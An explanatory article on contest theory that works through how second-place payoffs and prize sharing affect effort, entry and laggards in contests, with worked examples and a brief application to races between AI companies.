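# Second-place payoffs and how prize sharing affects laggards in innovation and AI races

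## What is a second-place payoff, and how can it change a race?

A second-place payoff is whatever the runner-up in a competition receives, such as the smaller cheque at a tennis final, a minor share of a market, or the salary an employee keeps when a colleague gets the promotion. Economists study these payoffs in contest theory, a branch of game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide). The field covers elections, lawsuits, wars, sport and the race to invent, and much of it is about how the size of the prizes affects how hard people compete.

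Sisak (2009) surveyed the research in *Multiple-Prize Contests* and concluded that a first prize always gives people a reason to put in effort, while second and later prizes have ambiguous effects. Much depends on who is competing, the type of contest and what its organiser wants from it.

### The basic terms

A contest is a competition in which people can't recover the effort they put in, and the rewards depend on who does better. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* gives the example of people trying to get a taxi by standing in a good spot. Someone who walks two blocks to a better corner and still misses the cab has lost that effort, whereas a shopper who doesn't get the goods keeps their money.

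W is the first prize and L is the second-place payoff. At the 2026 football World Cup, W was $51 million and L was $34 million (Henao and Dunbar, *The World Cup winner will earn $51 million under expanded purse*, 2026). The prize gap is the difference, W − L, which was $17 million in this case. Both finalists had secured at least $34 million before the final, so the prize money at stake in the match was the other $17 million.

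In a winner-take-all contest, L is zero. Azmat and Möller, in *Competition amongst Contests*, cite the 2005 Grand Challenge, in which DARPA, the American military's research agency, awarded $2 million to the fastest driverless car on a 132-mile desert course. Patent races are the standard business example. The law review article *Publish or Perish* describes the usual model, in which the first inventor takes the patent and its market, and the second accepts the loss and leaves. The article objects that real losers have other options. A firm that sees a rival about to win can publish its own findings, which may prevent the rival from getting a patent.

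In a winner-take-most race, which is milder and probably more common than winner-take-all, the winner gets the larger share of the prize and someone else gets the rest. For example, in a town with two newspapers, the bigger one may sell most of the advertising while the smaller one still makes a living.

The leader is the competitor who is ahead, and a laggard is one who is behind. A competitor can be ahead in position, like a marathon runner with a two-minute lead at the halfway mark, or in ability, like a runner who starts with a much faster personal best. Dropout is a competitor's decision to stop investing because the expected reward no longer covers the cost. A runner who leaves the course at 30 kilometres has dropped out, and the term here also includes a runner who decides not to race after seeing the list of entrants.

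### Three ways to pay a runner-up

"More for second place" can mean several things, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

Prize sharing in the strict sense means splitting a fixed total differently. One example is the world chess championship match between Gukesh D and Javokhir Sindarov, which the chess site ChessBase announced in *Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match 2026* (2026). The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ gave the terms in *Матч за титул чемпиона мира в Сингапуре* (2026), though the match is in Geneva, not Singapore as in the headline. Each player gets $200,000 from the $2.5 million fund for every game won, and the two divide the remainder equally, so a player who finishes one win ahead earns $200,000 more than the opponent. If the match goes to a tie-break, the winner gets $1.3 million and the loser $1.2 million. Because the total is fixed, moving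 one dollar from the winner to the loser narrows the prize gap by two.

The chess match also shows why W and L have to include more than prize money. The players in the tie-break were competing for the world title as well as $100,000, so W should include the title itself and whatever it earns the champion later.

Alternatively, the organiser can leave the first prize alone and add a second. Suppose a village fair has always given £100 for the best cake, and a local shop now offers £30 for the next best. The total grows from £100 to £130 and the winner loses nothing. Each pound added to the second prize narrows the gap between the prizes by one pound, instead of the two pounds it would if it were taken from the first prize.

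The remaining possibility is to pay the loser whether or not the loser finishes. When two colleagues compete for a promotion, for example, the one who misses out keeps the old salary even if he gave up trying months earlier. That salary is an unearned second prize. The £30 at the fair is an earned one, because the loser has to finish a cake to get it. This distinction is separate from who funds the payment, since an organiser could make finishing a condition of either a split prize or an added one. It matters a good deal for dropout, because a laggard who stops gives up an earned second prize but still receives an unearned one.

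### The lottery contest

A model simple enough to solve by hand can show how these changes affect effort. The usual choice is the lottery contest, which goes back to a 1980 paper by the economist Gordon Tullock. In its simplest form, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one firm spends 30 on research and its only rival spends 10, the first firm has a three-quarters chance of winning. More effort improves a firm's chances, but the bigger spender can still lose, which seems about right for research.

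In *A generalized Tullock contest*, Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010) give another reason for the Tullock contest's popularity. Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe showed in 2003 that, under certain conditions, innovation tournaments and patent races are strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest. Results from the raffle can therefore apply to races that look quite different.

Take two equally able competitors who care only about their average winnings. One puts in effort x, the other puts in effort y, and each unit of effort costs 1, win or lose. The first competitor receives W with probability x/(x + y) and L otherwise. On average, after costs, that comes to:

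L + (W − L) · x/(x + y) − x

L stands on its own at the front. The competitor collects it whatever happens, and effort only buys a better chance at the gap. It pays to add effort for as long as another unit brings in more than the 1 it costs, so the competitor stops where the two are equal:

(W − L) · y/(x + y)² = 1

Since the competitors are identical, in equilibrium (where neither can do better by changing course alone) they choose the same effort. Putting y = x turns the left-hand side into (W − L)/4x, and so:

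x = (W − L)/4

Each competitor spends a quarter of the prize gap, W − L, and wins half the time, so its average net payoff is L + (W − L)/4. Chowdhury and Sheremeta derive both formulas as a special case of a broader model in which each competitor's effort can also help or harm the other.

If W = 100 and L = 0, each competitor spends 25, and neither can gain by changing that amount. Spending 26 would raise a competitor's chance of winning from 50 per cent to just under 51 per cent, which is worth about 0.98 but costs 1. Spending 24 would save 1 but lose about 1.02 in expected winnings.

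Suppose a sponsor then adds a second prize of 30. The gap between the prizes falls to 70 and effort falls to 17.5. If the organiser instead takes the 30 out of the original 100, so that the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, the gap falls to 40 and effort to 10.

| | W | L | Prize gap | Effort by each | Average net payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
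| Second prize added on top | 100 | 30 | 70 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| Fixed total split | 70 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

The loser gets 30 in both of the lower rows, yet effort falls by 30 per cent in one and 60 per cent in the other. The effect of a second-place payoff therefore also depends on how the first-place payoff changes.

The quarter in the formula depends on each side paying its own costs, win or lose. Chowdhury and Sheremeta discuss an earlier model of entrepreneurs who borrow to fund their research and go bankrupt if they lose, so that only the winner ends up paying. With no second prize, each then spends a third of W, or 33.3 in the example above. Relief from costs also benefits the loser, but it encourages effort where a cash prize for losing discourages it, because it makes a failed attempt cheaper while giving nothing to someone who never tried.

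### Two opposing forces

A higher L raises the reward for taking part and lowers the extra reward for winning. The table shows both effects. Net payoffs rise from 25 to 47.5 or 40, so competitors are better off being in the contest, but they put in less effort.

Only the fall in effort affects what anyone does in this model, however. Both competitors are in the contest by assumption. They pay no entry fee, they have nothing better to do elsewhere, and even with L = 0 they come out 25 ahead on average. Neither is anywhere near leaving, so a more generous payoff has nobody to keep in. Liu and Treich (2021), in *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests*, put the point in another way. They study a guaranteed "bottom prize" for every loser, and note that it is mathematically the same as making every competitor richer by that amount and then holding a contest for a single prize. That single prize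 is the gap. When the money for the bottom prize comes out of a fixed budget, the gap shrinks and competitors who care only about average winnings do less. (People who dislike risk can react differently.)

The two-player model assumes two identical competitors who both always take part, so a higher second-place payoff, L, can only reduce effort. The model cannot represent a laggard who stays in the race for the second-place payoff, so its result is not evidence that second prizes weaken races in general.

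Azmat and Möller call the two forces the incentive effect and the participation effect. The incentive effect is the effort lost among a given set of competitors when an organiser splits the money into several prizes. The participation effect is the gain from attracting more competitors. Azmat and Möller observe that research on contest design has commonly taken the set of competitors as given, which leaves out the participation effect. In their own model, two contests compete for the same entrants, so the prizes affect who enters as well as how hard they try.

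Two players are also too few because the loser gets second place automatically, so nobody has to compete for it. If there is a third competitor and last place gets nothing, second place becomes worth competing for. Szymanski and Valletti show in *First and Second Prizes in Imperfectly Discriminating Contests* that a second prize can be the best way to elicit effort when one of three contestants is very strong. The other two may have little hope of winning, but they can still try to beat each other. A weaker competitor may also need a large enough L to justify the cost of entering.

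Companies racing to build advanced AI pay for chips and researchers long before they know whose system will sell best. In a winner-take-all race, a company that fell far enough behind would have reason to stop spending, and the leader could then slow down, perhaps to spend longer on safety testing, without much fear of being overtaken. If the runner-up earns well, rivals may never have reason to quit, so a leader that plans to slow down only after they do could wait indefinitely. But a good second-place payoff also makes being overtaken less damaging, which should make it easier for the leader to slow down while its rivals are still competing.

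## When does splitting a fixed prize raise total effort?

In 1902 the English statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between the winner of a competition and the runner-up. He proposed £75 and £25. The best split depends on what the organiser wants from the competition, which Galton never stated.

Economists usually assume that a contest's organiser wants to maximise participants' total effort. Under that assumption, Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, answered Galton's question for a fixed sum of prize money that can be divided among several ranks. Nobody chooses the split in a market, but the same calculations show how hard firms would work under whatever split the market produces.

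Among risk-neutral contestants, who care only about their average winnings, splitting a fixed prize can raise total effort only if there are at least three of them. With two, as in the lottery contest, splitting the prize lowers effort.

### Contestants of different ability

In Moldovanu and Sela's model, contestants know their own ability and how ability varies in the population, but not how able their rivals are. A more able contestant is one who finds each unit of effort easier. Contestants choose their effort at the same time, and the organiser ranks them by effort alone, so the hardest worker always wins, unlike in the lottery contest.

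In equilibrium, more able contestants work harder, so a contestant's rank depends on how many rivals are more able. In a contest of three, someone who is less able than a share s of the population comes first with probability (1 − s)² and second with probability 2s(1 − s). The chance of winning rises steadily with ability. The chance of coming second is zero for the least able person, rises to one half at the middle of the ability ranking, and falls back to zero for the most able person, who always wins.

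The least able contestant can't expect to win anything and does nothing. Each small step up in ability raises expected winnings a little, and the contestant adds effort whose cost, at that level of ability, equals the gain. Each contestant's total effort is the sum of these additions up to their own level. First-prize money adds effort at every step. Second-prize money adds effort in the lower half of the ability ranking, where greater ability makes second place more likely, and reduces effort in the upper half, where greater ability makes second place less likely.

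Moldovanu and Sela work out an example in which the cost of a unit of effort, c, is anywhere between 0.5 for the ablest and 1 for the least able, with every value equally likely. If costs are linear, meaning that each further unit costs the same as the last, then:

effort = W · A(c) + L · B(c)

A(c) = 8(c − 1 − ln c)

B(c) = 16(1 − c) + 12 ln c

A is the effort that one unit of first-prize money draws out, and B is the effort from one unit of second-prize money. For the ablest contestant, A is 1.55 and B is −0.32. B is negative because a good second prize makes losing more comfortable for the strong rivals just behind, so they put in less effort and the ablest contestant can win with less. For a middling contestant, with c at 0.75, A is 0.30 and B is 0.55. For a weak contestant, with c at 0.9, A is 0.04 and B is 0.34.

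Moving money from the first prize to the second makes the most able 37 per cent of the population work less and the other 63 per cent work more. If outside money funds the second prize instead, only the most able 9 per cent work less than before. Average effort then rises, unlike in the two-player lottery, because there is now a third place to avoid.

Even so, a single prize is best in this example. The people who slow down reduce their effort by more than the others increase theirs, and each unit of money moved lowers effort by 0.137 units on average. Moldovanu and Sela prove that with linear costs, one prize is best for any spread of abilities, no matter how many people are in the middle. This is because first-prize money works mainly on able people, who produce effort more easily.

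### Why the shape of costs matters

Costs are convex if each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as when a tired person works a fourteenth hour. They are concave if each further unit costs less, as when most of the expense is in getting started.

Suppose the cost of effort rises with its square. Everyone's effort is then the square root of the figure in the linear case. Square roots shrink big numbers more than small ones, so the ablest contestant, who was far ahead, has less extra effort to lose when the first prize falls. Moldovanu and Sela calculate that the best split in their example is now about 63 per cent for the winner and 37 per cent for the runner-up. Their formulas give these efforts, with total prize money of 1:

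| | Ablest (c = 0.5) | Middle (c = 0.75) | Weak (c = 0.9) | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear costs, one prize | 1.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Linear costs, 63/37 split | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Squared costs, one prize | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Squared costs, 63/37 split | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The split lowers average effort by about 11 per cent when costs are linear and raises it by about 4 per cent when they are squared. That is a fairly small gain for giving away more than a third of the first prize, and convex costs don't guarantee even that much. A second prize helps only if moving the first pound to it raises average effort, which depends on the number of contestants, the spread of abilities and how steeply costs rise. With concave costs, the most able contestant's lead grows instead of shrinking, and a single prize is always best.

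In the squared-cost example, the option of charging an entry fee does not remove the case for a second prize, even though a fee keeps out many of the middling and weak contestants whom a second prize encourages. With a single prize, any fee lowers total effort. The organiser gets the most effort by charging no fee and paying two prizes.

Moldovanu and Sela also mention a $20 prize that the economist Avinash Dixit offered to the student who clapped longest at the end of his game theory course. They report that the pain of clapping is highly convex and recommend several prizes.

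### Identical contestants

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, studied contestants who know they are equally able. They found that with convex costs, making the prizes more unequal always discourages effort. This result is much stronger than Moldovanu and Sela's, in which several prizes are only sometimes better.

*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) sets out the reasoning. If all contestants planned the same effort, any one could win outright by doing slightly more. No single level of effort is stable, so contestants choose at random from a range so that rivals can't predict their effort. Competition then drives the average net gain to zero. With n contestants and prize money of 1, each contestant on average wins 1/n and puts in effort worth 1/n, however the organiser divides the money.

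The split therefore changes only how widely contestants' efforts vary, not how much they spend. A big first prize encourages them to try either very hard or hardly at all. With convex costs, this produces less total effort for the same spending, because very high effort is disproportionately expensive.

Suppose three contestants compete for a single prize of 1, and effort x costs x². Someone who puts in effort x beats both rivals with probability F(x)², where F(x) is the chance that a given rival puts in less than x. The average net gain has to be zero, so F(x)² = x² and F(x) = x. Effort is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.50. If the organiser instead splits the prize equally between the top two, nobody puts in more than 0.71, and average effort rises to 0.56. Each contestant's average cost is one third in both cases.

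With linear costs, average effort is one third whether or not the prize is split. If costs are concave (say, the square root of effort), the single prize produces higher average effort, 0.20 against 0.13 with the split.

When costs are convex, splitting the prize equally among everyone except the last-place contestant produces the most total effort. Fang and colleagues conclude that softer grading curves and less intense promotion contests can raise output as well as reduce inequality. They also find that adding contestants discourages effort.

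Baranski and Goel (2024) study contests in which ability takes a limited number of values, such as high, medium and low, and contestants know their own ability but are uncertain about their rivals'. Any such uncertainty breaks the tie under linear costs in favour of the single prize, which is also the unique best choice when costs are concave. Moving money between ranks below first place can raise or lower effort, depending on how common each level of ability is.

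### Luck that contestants can't control

In the models so far, whoever works hardest always wins. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen added luck in 1981, in a model of workers who compete for pay at the same firm. A worker's output is effort plus a random amount, and the firm ranks workers by output.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) point out in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that when workers are identical and risk-neutral, many different pay scales can be equally good in models of this kind. The differences in pay between ranks have to produce the effort the firm wants, and average pay has to be high enough for workers to take the job. With only two ranks, these two requirements determine both payments. With five ranks, the firm chooses five payments but still has only two requirements to meet, so many pay scales will work.

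The equivalence holds only if the firm can choose the total prize money. Drugov and Ryvkin fix the total, as Galton did, and rule out negative prizes. The organiser then wants to put the money where a little extra effort is most likely to change someone's rank, which depends on the kind of luck involved.

Contestants in their model all have convex costs and put in the same effort in equilibrium, so luck alone decides the order. When luck is light-tailed, as with a bell curve, extreme results are rare and the leading contestants finish fairly close together. A little more effort could easily turn second place into first, so total effort is highest when the winner gets the whole prize. The lottery contest is mathematically a contest with light-tailed luck, and a single prize is best there too.

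With heavy-tailed luck, a few people do far better than everyone else. Suppose ten contestants draw their luck from a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x. Typical draws, from best to worst, are roughly 11, 5.5, 3.7 and so on down to 1.2 and 1.1. The runner-up trails the winner by more than five units, which no reasonable amount of extra work would close, while ninth and tenth place are only about 0.1 apart. Effort makes the most difference near the bottom, so the organiser should pay the top nine equally and give the last nothing. Drugov and Ryvkin's formula implies that, for this power law, the reward for a little extra effort is five times as large with nine equal prizes as with one. If the cost of effort rises with its square, contestants work five times as hard.

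The precise test uses the failure rate, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), which is the chance that someone's luck is about x, given that it is at least x. Here F(x) is the chance of luck below x, and f(x) is its density. If the failure rate rises with x, a single prize is best. If it falls, as in a power law, it is best to pay everyone but the last. If it is constant, all splits that leave the last with nothing are equally good. Many heavy-tailed distributions have a failure rate that rises and then falls, and the best number of prizes is then often between these two extremes. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples with ten contestants, four or five equal prizes are best.

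When there is enough luck, contestants no longer need to vary their effort to keep rivals guessing, so a large first prize doesn't push them to extreme, high-cost levels of effort. Convex costs therefore don't favour sharing the prize the way they do in Fang and colleagues' model.

### Large contests and people who dislike risk

The results so far assume that people care only about average winnings. Most people would probably prefer a certain £50,000 to an even chance of £100,000 or nothing, and a second £50,000 is worth less to them than the first.

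*Performance-maximizing large contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2020) works out the best prizes for contests with very many contestants, who may differ in ability. When contestants dislike risk and their costs are convex, which Olszewski and Siegel regard as typical, the organiser should award many prizes that decline gradually with rank.

Raising any one prize has two effects. People just below that rank compete harder for it, until the extra effort offsets the whole gain. Everyone above it can relax a little, because slipping down a few places hurts less. It makes sense to start with the top prize, since nobody is above it to relax and the most able contestant values the money most. If contestants dislike risk, each pound added to the top prize matters less to them than the one before, so at some point the next pound raises total effort more in second place, later in third, and so on down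 the list. If they enjoy risk, each pound matters more than the last, so the organiser should make the top prizes as large as the rules allow.

Risk aversion and convex costs both favour more prizes, but to different extents. If contestants are risk-averse and costs are linear, those below a certain rank should get nothing. If contestants are risk-neutral and costs are convex, nearly everyone should get a prize, provided the first bit of effort costs almost nothing.

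These results are approximations that become accurate in large contests, so they may be inaccurate for a race among five companies. One of Olszewski and Siegel's examples is the US National Science Foundation, which receives more than 40,000 grant applications a year. Their method is also unsuitable for an organiser who wants the single best invention rather than good work from everybody.

### Contestants who choose their own risks

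In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a contest at Rainhill to find the best locomotive. One entry, *Cycloped*, used a horse for power and was fairly predictable. *Novelty* was a new design that might have been extremely powerful or failed badly. The winner, *Rocket*, was a steam engine that combined several recent inventions. The entrants had to decide how much risk to take as well as how hard to work.

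Kim and colleagues add a choice of risk to the contest with identical contestants. Each contestant chooses a costly level of effort and may then add any fair gamble at no further cost. For example, someone whose effort would give a result of 10 can accept the 10 or take an even chance of 0 or 20. Results can't go below zero.

With convex costs, contestants now work at a steady rate, and the variation in their results comes from the gamble. A large first prize still makes them want extreme results, but they no longer need occasional bursts of very high-cost effort to get them. The reason Fang and colleagues found for sharing the prize therefore no longer applies.

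The mathematics is short. In equilibrium a contestant's expected winnings rise in a straight line with the result, up to the value of the top prize, because any dip would give someone a reason to gamble across it. Average winnings are 1/n and the average result is x, the common level of effort, so the slope of the line is 1/(nx). Contestants add effort until one more unit costs what it brings in:

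marginal cost at x = 1/(nx)

The prizes don't appear in the equation, so every split that gives last place nothing produces the same effort. For three contestants with squared costs, effort x is 0.41. When the same contestants couldn't gamble, they put in 0.50 with one prize and 0.56 with two, so being able to gamble reduces effort in both cases.

Under other cost shapes, a single prize produces more effort than a split one. If costs are concave, contestants gain nothing from the gamble, and a single prize brings the most effort, as before. Kim and colleagues also examine costs that are concave at first and then convex, and the reverse, and find that a single prize gives the highest average effort in both cases.

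When costs are convex throughout, the tie holds only if gambling is free. If taking risks costs even a little, the single prize becomes the worst choice, because it leads to the largest gambles, and paying everyone but the last becomes the best. If avoiding risk costs money instead, for instance because careful testing is expensive, the single prize is strictly best.

The organiser may care about more than total effort. In the three-person example, one prize and two equal prizes produce the same average result, but the best of the three results averages 0.73 with one prize and 0.55 with two. Someone who needs one working vaccine would prefer the single prize. A public research funder who wants steady progress across a whole field might well share the money, and Kim and colleagues expect such funders to share it.

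### Which conditions fit expensive research?

| Contestants | Costs and luck | Split that brings the most effort |
|---|---|---|
| Private differences in ability | Linear or concave costs, no luck | One prize |
| Private differences in ability | Sufficiently convex costs, no luck | Two or more prizes |
| Identical | Convex costs, no luck | Equal prizes for all but the last |
| Identical | Convex costs, light-tailed luck | One prize |
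| Identical | Convex costs, power-law luck | Equal prizes for all but the last |
| Very many, who dislike risk | Convex costs | Many prizes, declining gradually |
| Identical, free to gamble | Convex costs | Any split that leaves the last with nothing |
| Identical, free to gamble | Concave or mixed costs | One prize |

Research probably has rising marginal costs once a project is under way, which favours sharing the prize. A laboratory that wants to finish in one year instead of two has to hire quickly, pay more for equipment and run experiments in parallel that it would rather run in sequence. But research also has heavy start-up costs, since a firm may have to build the laboratory before it can learn anything. Kim and colleagues find that a single prize is best for some cost curves, including those that are concave at first and convex later.

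Breakthroughs are plausibly heavy-tailed, with a few ideas worth more than all the others together. If the heavy tail comes purely from luck, Drugov and Ryvkin's results favour sharing the prize, perhaps among nearly everyone. But researchers also choose how much risk to take, since a team can improve a proven design or bet on an untested one. To the extent that they do, Kim and colleagues' model fits better and the case for sharing is weaker.

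Rising costs and heavy-tailed luck both favour sharing, while start-up costs and the freedom to gamble favour a single prize or make the split irrelevant. None of these models includes both heavy-tailed luck that nobody controls and risks that competitors choose, so they can't show which matters more. Field tests of different prize splits are a better guide. One very strong contestant can also change whether sharing raises total effort, because the others may be left competing only for second place.

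## Does a second prize bring a weaker competitor back in?

A competitor with little chance of winning may not try very hard, which lets the favourite ease off too. Economists call this the discouragement effect. A second prize can counter it by giving the weaker competitor something else to aim for.

### One very strong contestant

A raffle shows how a second prize can raise effort in the case that Szymanski and Valletti studied, with one very strong contestant and two weaker ones. Contestants buy tickets with their effort, and the organiser draws one ticket for the first prize, removes all of the winner's tickets and draws again for the second. The prizes add up to 100. Each unit of effort costs the strong contestant 1 and the two weak ones 10. In equilibrium they choose these efforts:

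| Second prize | Strong contestant's effort | Each weak contestant's effort | Total effort | Strong contestant's chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 0.45 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.76 | 11.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 1.00 | 11.3 | 82% |
| 40 | 6.8 | 1.30 | 9.4 | 72% |

With a single prize, each weak contestant has about a 5 per cent chance of winning and makes little effort. With a second prize, the strong contestant usually wins the first draw and her tickets leave the drum. The other two then have an even chance of second place, so they have more reason to buy tickets. When the second prize is 20, they put in more than twice as much effort as they do with a single prize.

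A second prize of 10 makes the strong contestant work harder, even though it cuts the first prize from 100 to 90. When her rivals held almost no tickets, she was nearly sure to win, and buying more would have added little. Now her rivals are a greater threat, so she has more reason to buy tickets. If the second prize is much larger, she minds losing less and works less. With a second prize of 40, total effort is slightly lower than with no second prize.

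In this raffle, a small second prize raises total effort only if the gap in ability is fairly large, with the weak contestants' cost of effort more than about 3.2 times the strong one's. Szymanski and Valletti also consider competitive balance, which matters in sport because spectators like an uncertain result. The second prize improves balance too, and continues to do so as it grows, even after total effort has started to fall.

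Sharing can also be useful when there are only two contestants. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two players with unequal costs who compete in several contests at once, as two firms might in several regional markets. If the prize can depend only on how many contests each player wins, the rule that produces the most effort splits it unless one player wins by a large enough margin. If the organiser can treat the players differently, the best rule may instead give the weaker player a head start. Both results hold only if luck plays a large enough part in each contest.

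### When it costs money to enter

The raffle model has no entry fee, so even weak competitors always invest a little. If there are start-up costs, a weak competitor may decide not to enter.

Suppose two firms compete in a lottery contest for prizes that total 100. Entry costs each firm 10, and each unit of effort then costs the strong firm 1 and the weak firm 3. Each firm knows whether the other has entered before it chooses its effort. The second-place payoff, L, goes only to a firm that enters, so it is an earned second prize.

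If both enter, the prize gap is 100 − 2L. Let x be the strong firm's effort and y the weak firm's. Each adds effort until another unit brings in only what it costs:

(100 − 2L) · y/(x + y)² = 1

(100 − 2L) · x/(x + y)² = 3

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x = 3y, so the strong firm wins three-quarters of the time. Putting that back into either equation gives:

y = (100 − 2L)/16

total effort = (100 − 2L)/4

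With no second prize, the weak firm would put in 6.25 units of effort if it entered, at a cost of 18.75. It would have a one-in-four chance of winning 100, which is worth 25 on average. Subtracting the cost of effort leaves 6.25, less than the entry cost of 10, so the weak firm stays out. The strong firm then wins 100 for almost no effort.

A second prize changes the weak firm's average gain from entering to:

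L + (100 − 2L)/16 − 10

This reaches zero when L is 30/7, or about 4.3.

| L | Weak firm's average gain from entering | Does it enter? | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.75 | No | Almost 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | No | Almost 0 |
| 4.3 | Just above 0 | Yes | 22.9 |
| 10 | 5 | Yes | 20 |
| 25 | 18.1 | Yes | 12.5 |
| 50 | 40 | Yes | 0 |

A small second prize can therefore start a race, but raising the prize further reduces total effort. Raising the second prize, L, from 4 to 4.3 increases total effort from almost nothing to 22.9. Each further unit of L lowers total effort by half a unit, and when L is 50, both firms enter, collect 50 each and make no effort.

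The source of the money matters less here than in the two-player contest without an entry cost. If a sponsor funds the second prize and the first stays at 100, the weak firm enters when L is 4, and total effort is 24.

Whether the firm has to earn the payoff matters much more. If the weak firm gets L even when it stays out, it gains only a chance at the gap between first and second prize by entering. That chance is worth (100 − 2L)/16, which is at most 6.25, so no unearned second prize would bring it in.

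An organiser who knows which firm is weak could do slightly better with a refund than with a second prize. Moving 4 from the first prize towards the weak firm's entry cost also brings that firm in, and total effort is 24 instead of 22.9. The firm gets the refund whether it wins or loses, so the refund doesn't reward losing.

Attracting more entrants doesn't always justify a second prize. In Azmat and Möller's model of contests competing for the same participants, organisers who want the most total effort still give the whole prize to the winner, while those who want the most participants offer several prizes. In the example above, the second prize raises effort because if one firm stays out, the other has no competition.

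The example also shows that unequal ability need not reduce effort by itself. With no entry cost and no second prize, the two firms would produce a total effort of 25, the same as two equal firms that each paid 2 per unit of effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, studied widely used models in which everyone chooses effort once. They concluded that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in those models, and in one large class of models they found that unequal ability can either raise or lower total effort.

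Part of the difficulty is how the models define strength. *Player strength and effort in contests* points out that many of them treat a strong player as someone who finds effort easier or values the prize more, which always gives that player more reason to work. A strong player in real life might work less because he expects to win anyway.

### When second place is worth more to some than to others

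The two firms above agree on what each prize is worth. Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (2023). In their example, employees compete for two management jobs, one at the New York headquarters and a lower-paid one in Tel Aviv. Everyone prefers New York, but an Israeli candidate may value the Tel Aviv job more than an American does.

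In their model, the highest effort always wins, and everyone knows what the prizes are worth to everyone else. Two contestants are strong, meaning that they value first place more than the third contestant does. In one example, first and second place are worth 10 and 5 to the strong contestants, and 4 and 2 to the weak one. The weak contestant stays out, so each strong contestant is sure of a prize worth at least 5. They compete only for the extra 5 that first place is worth, and choose their efforts at random between 0 and 5.

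The weak contestant is right to stay out. An effort of 1 would beat each strong rival with probability one-fifth, giving a 4 per cent chance of first place and a 32 per cent chance of second. Together these chances are worth 0.8, which is less than the effort of 1. If the weak contestant valued second place at 3 instead of 2, the same effort would have an expected value of 1.12, and competing would be worthwhile.

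The weak contestant can even be the only one who gains. Suppose the strong contestants value first place at 100 and second place at 5, while the weak one values them at 90 and 80. The strong ones get almost nothing for coming second, so they compete so hard for first place that they only break even on average. The weak contestant never needs to put in more than about 49. At that level, it has a 22 per cent chance of first place and a 50 per cent chance of second, which together are worth about 59, so it comes out about 10 ahead.

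Cohen and colleagues prove that strong and weak contestants never both gain on average in the three-person contest. When there are more than three contestants and all but one are identical, the identical ones always break even. Only the one that differs can gain, and it may be weaker than the rest when it comes to first place. A company that is content with second place might therefore have more reason to compete than its chance of winning suggests.

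An organiser who wants to encourage weaker contestants could also reserve a prize for them. *Semi-Targeted All-Pay Auctions* distinguishes such a prize from an ordinary second prize, which anyone can win. A strong contestant who loses gets nothing from the reserved prize, so losing is less attractive to them than it would be with an ordinary second prize.

### Does a wider gap in ability call for more sharing?

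Szymanski and Valletti's result suggests that organisers should split the prize when contestants are very unequal. *Allocation of prizes in asymmetric all-pay auctions* also finds that offering several prizes can produce the most effort when contestants value them differently and everyone knows this.

Minor (2010) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Increasing Effort through Softening Incentives in Contests*, a paper from the 2011 American Economic Association conference. Minor found that prize sharing matters most when contestants have similar abilities. The paper builds on Moldovanu and Sela's model, in which contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'.

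The table below uses Moldovanu and Sela's formulas to compare a single prize of 1 with two prizes of 0.5. It assumes three contestants, a cost of effort that rises with the square of effort, and abilities spread evenly over the range shown.

| Spread of abilities | Average effort, one prize | Average effort, two equal prizes | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.50 | 0.56 | +11% |
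| Ablest pay half as much for effort as the least able | 0.57 | 0.59 | +4% |
| Ablest pay a tenth as much | 0.69 | 0.65 | −7% |

Sharing the prize money helps when abilities are similar, for the same reason it does in Fang and colleagues' contest between identical people. When abilities differ a lot, the most able competitors can produce much more effort for the same money, and the first prize is what motivates them.

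Minor's own proof uses a simpler cost function, in which each unit of effort costs the same up to a fixed limit, such as the number of hours in a day. With a single prize, the most able contestants want to exceed that limit but can't. Two equal prizes roughly halve the effort they want to make, so the limit no longer affects them.

The problem with this proof is that it assumes contestants below the limit don't change their plans. If several contestants tie at the limit, the organiser has to draw lots, and someone just below it would gain by moving up to join them. With nearly identical contestants, these moves make up for all the lost effort. However, the figures in the table don't depend on a limit, and they support Minor's conclusion.

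Minor also finds that sharing becomes more attractive as the number of contestants grows. With squared costs and five contestants, Minor's calculation gives the runner-up 64 per cent of the money. A second prize larger than the first would normally give the ablest contestants a reason to hold back. Minor deals with this by capping effort and drawing lots for the prizes among everyone who reaches the cap.

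The two sides disagree mainly because they assume different things about what contestants know. In Szymanski and Valletti's contest, everybody knows who the favourite is and that nobody else is close. A second prize makes the weak contestants try harder, which puts pressure on the favourite.

In Minor's contest, some contestants may turn out to be much better than others, but nobody knows in advance who the favourite is. Even a very able contestant has to allow that a rival may be just as able, so she keeps working even if there is no second prize to encourage the others.

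Luck matters too. In a raffle, a weak contestant who buys more tickets reduces the favourite's chance of winning. In Minor's model the ablest contestant always wins, so extra effort by a weak one does not reduce her chance.

Most real competitions are probably somewhere in between, where one competitor is likely to be ahead but it is unclear by how much. Sisak suggested that several prizes might still be best then, even if each unit of effort is just as hard as the last. Baranski and Goel showed that this is wrong when everyone's ability comes from the same distribution.

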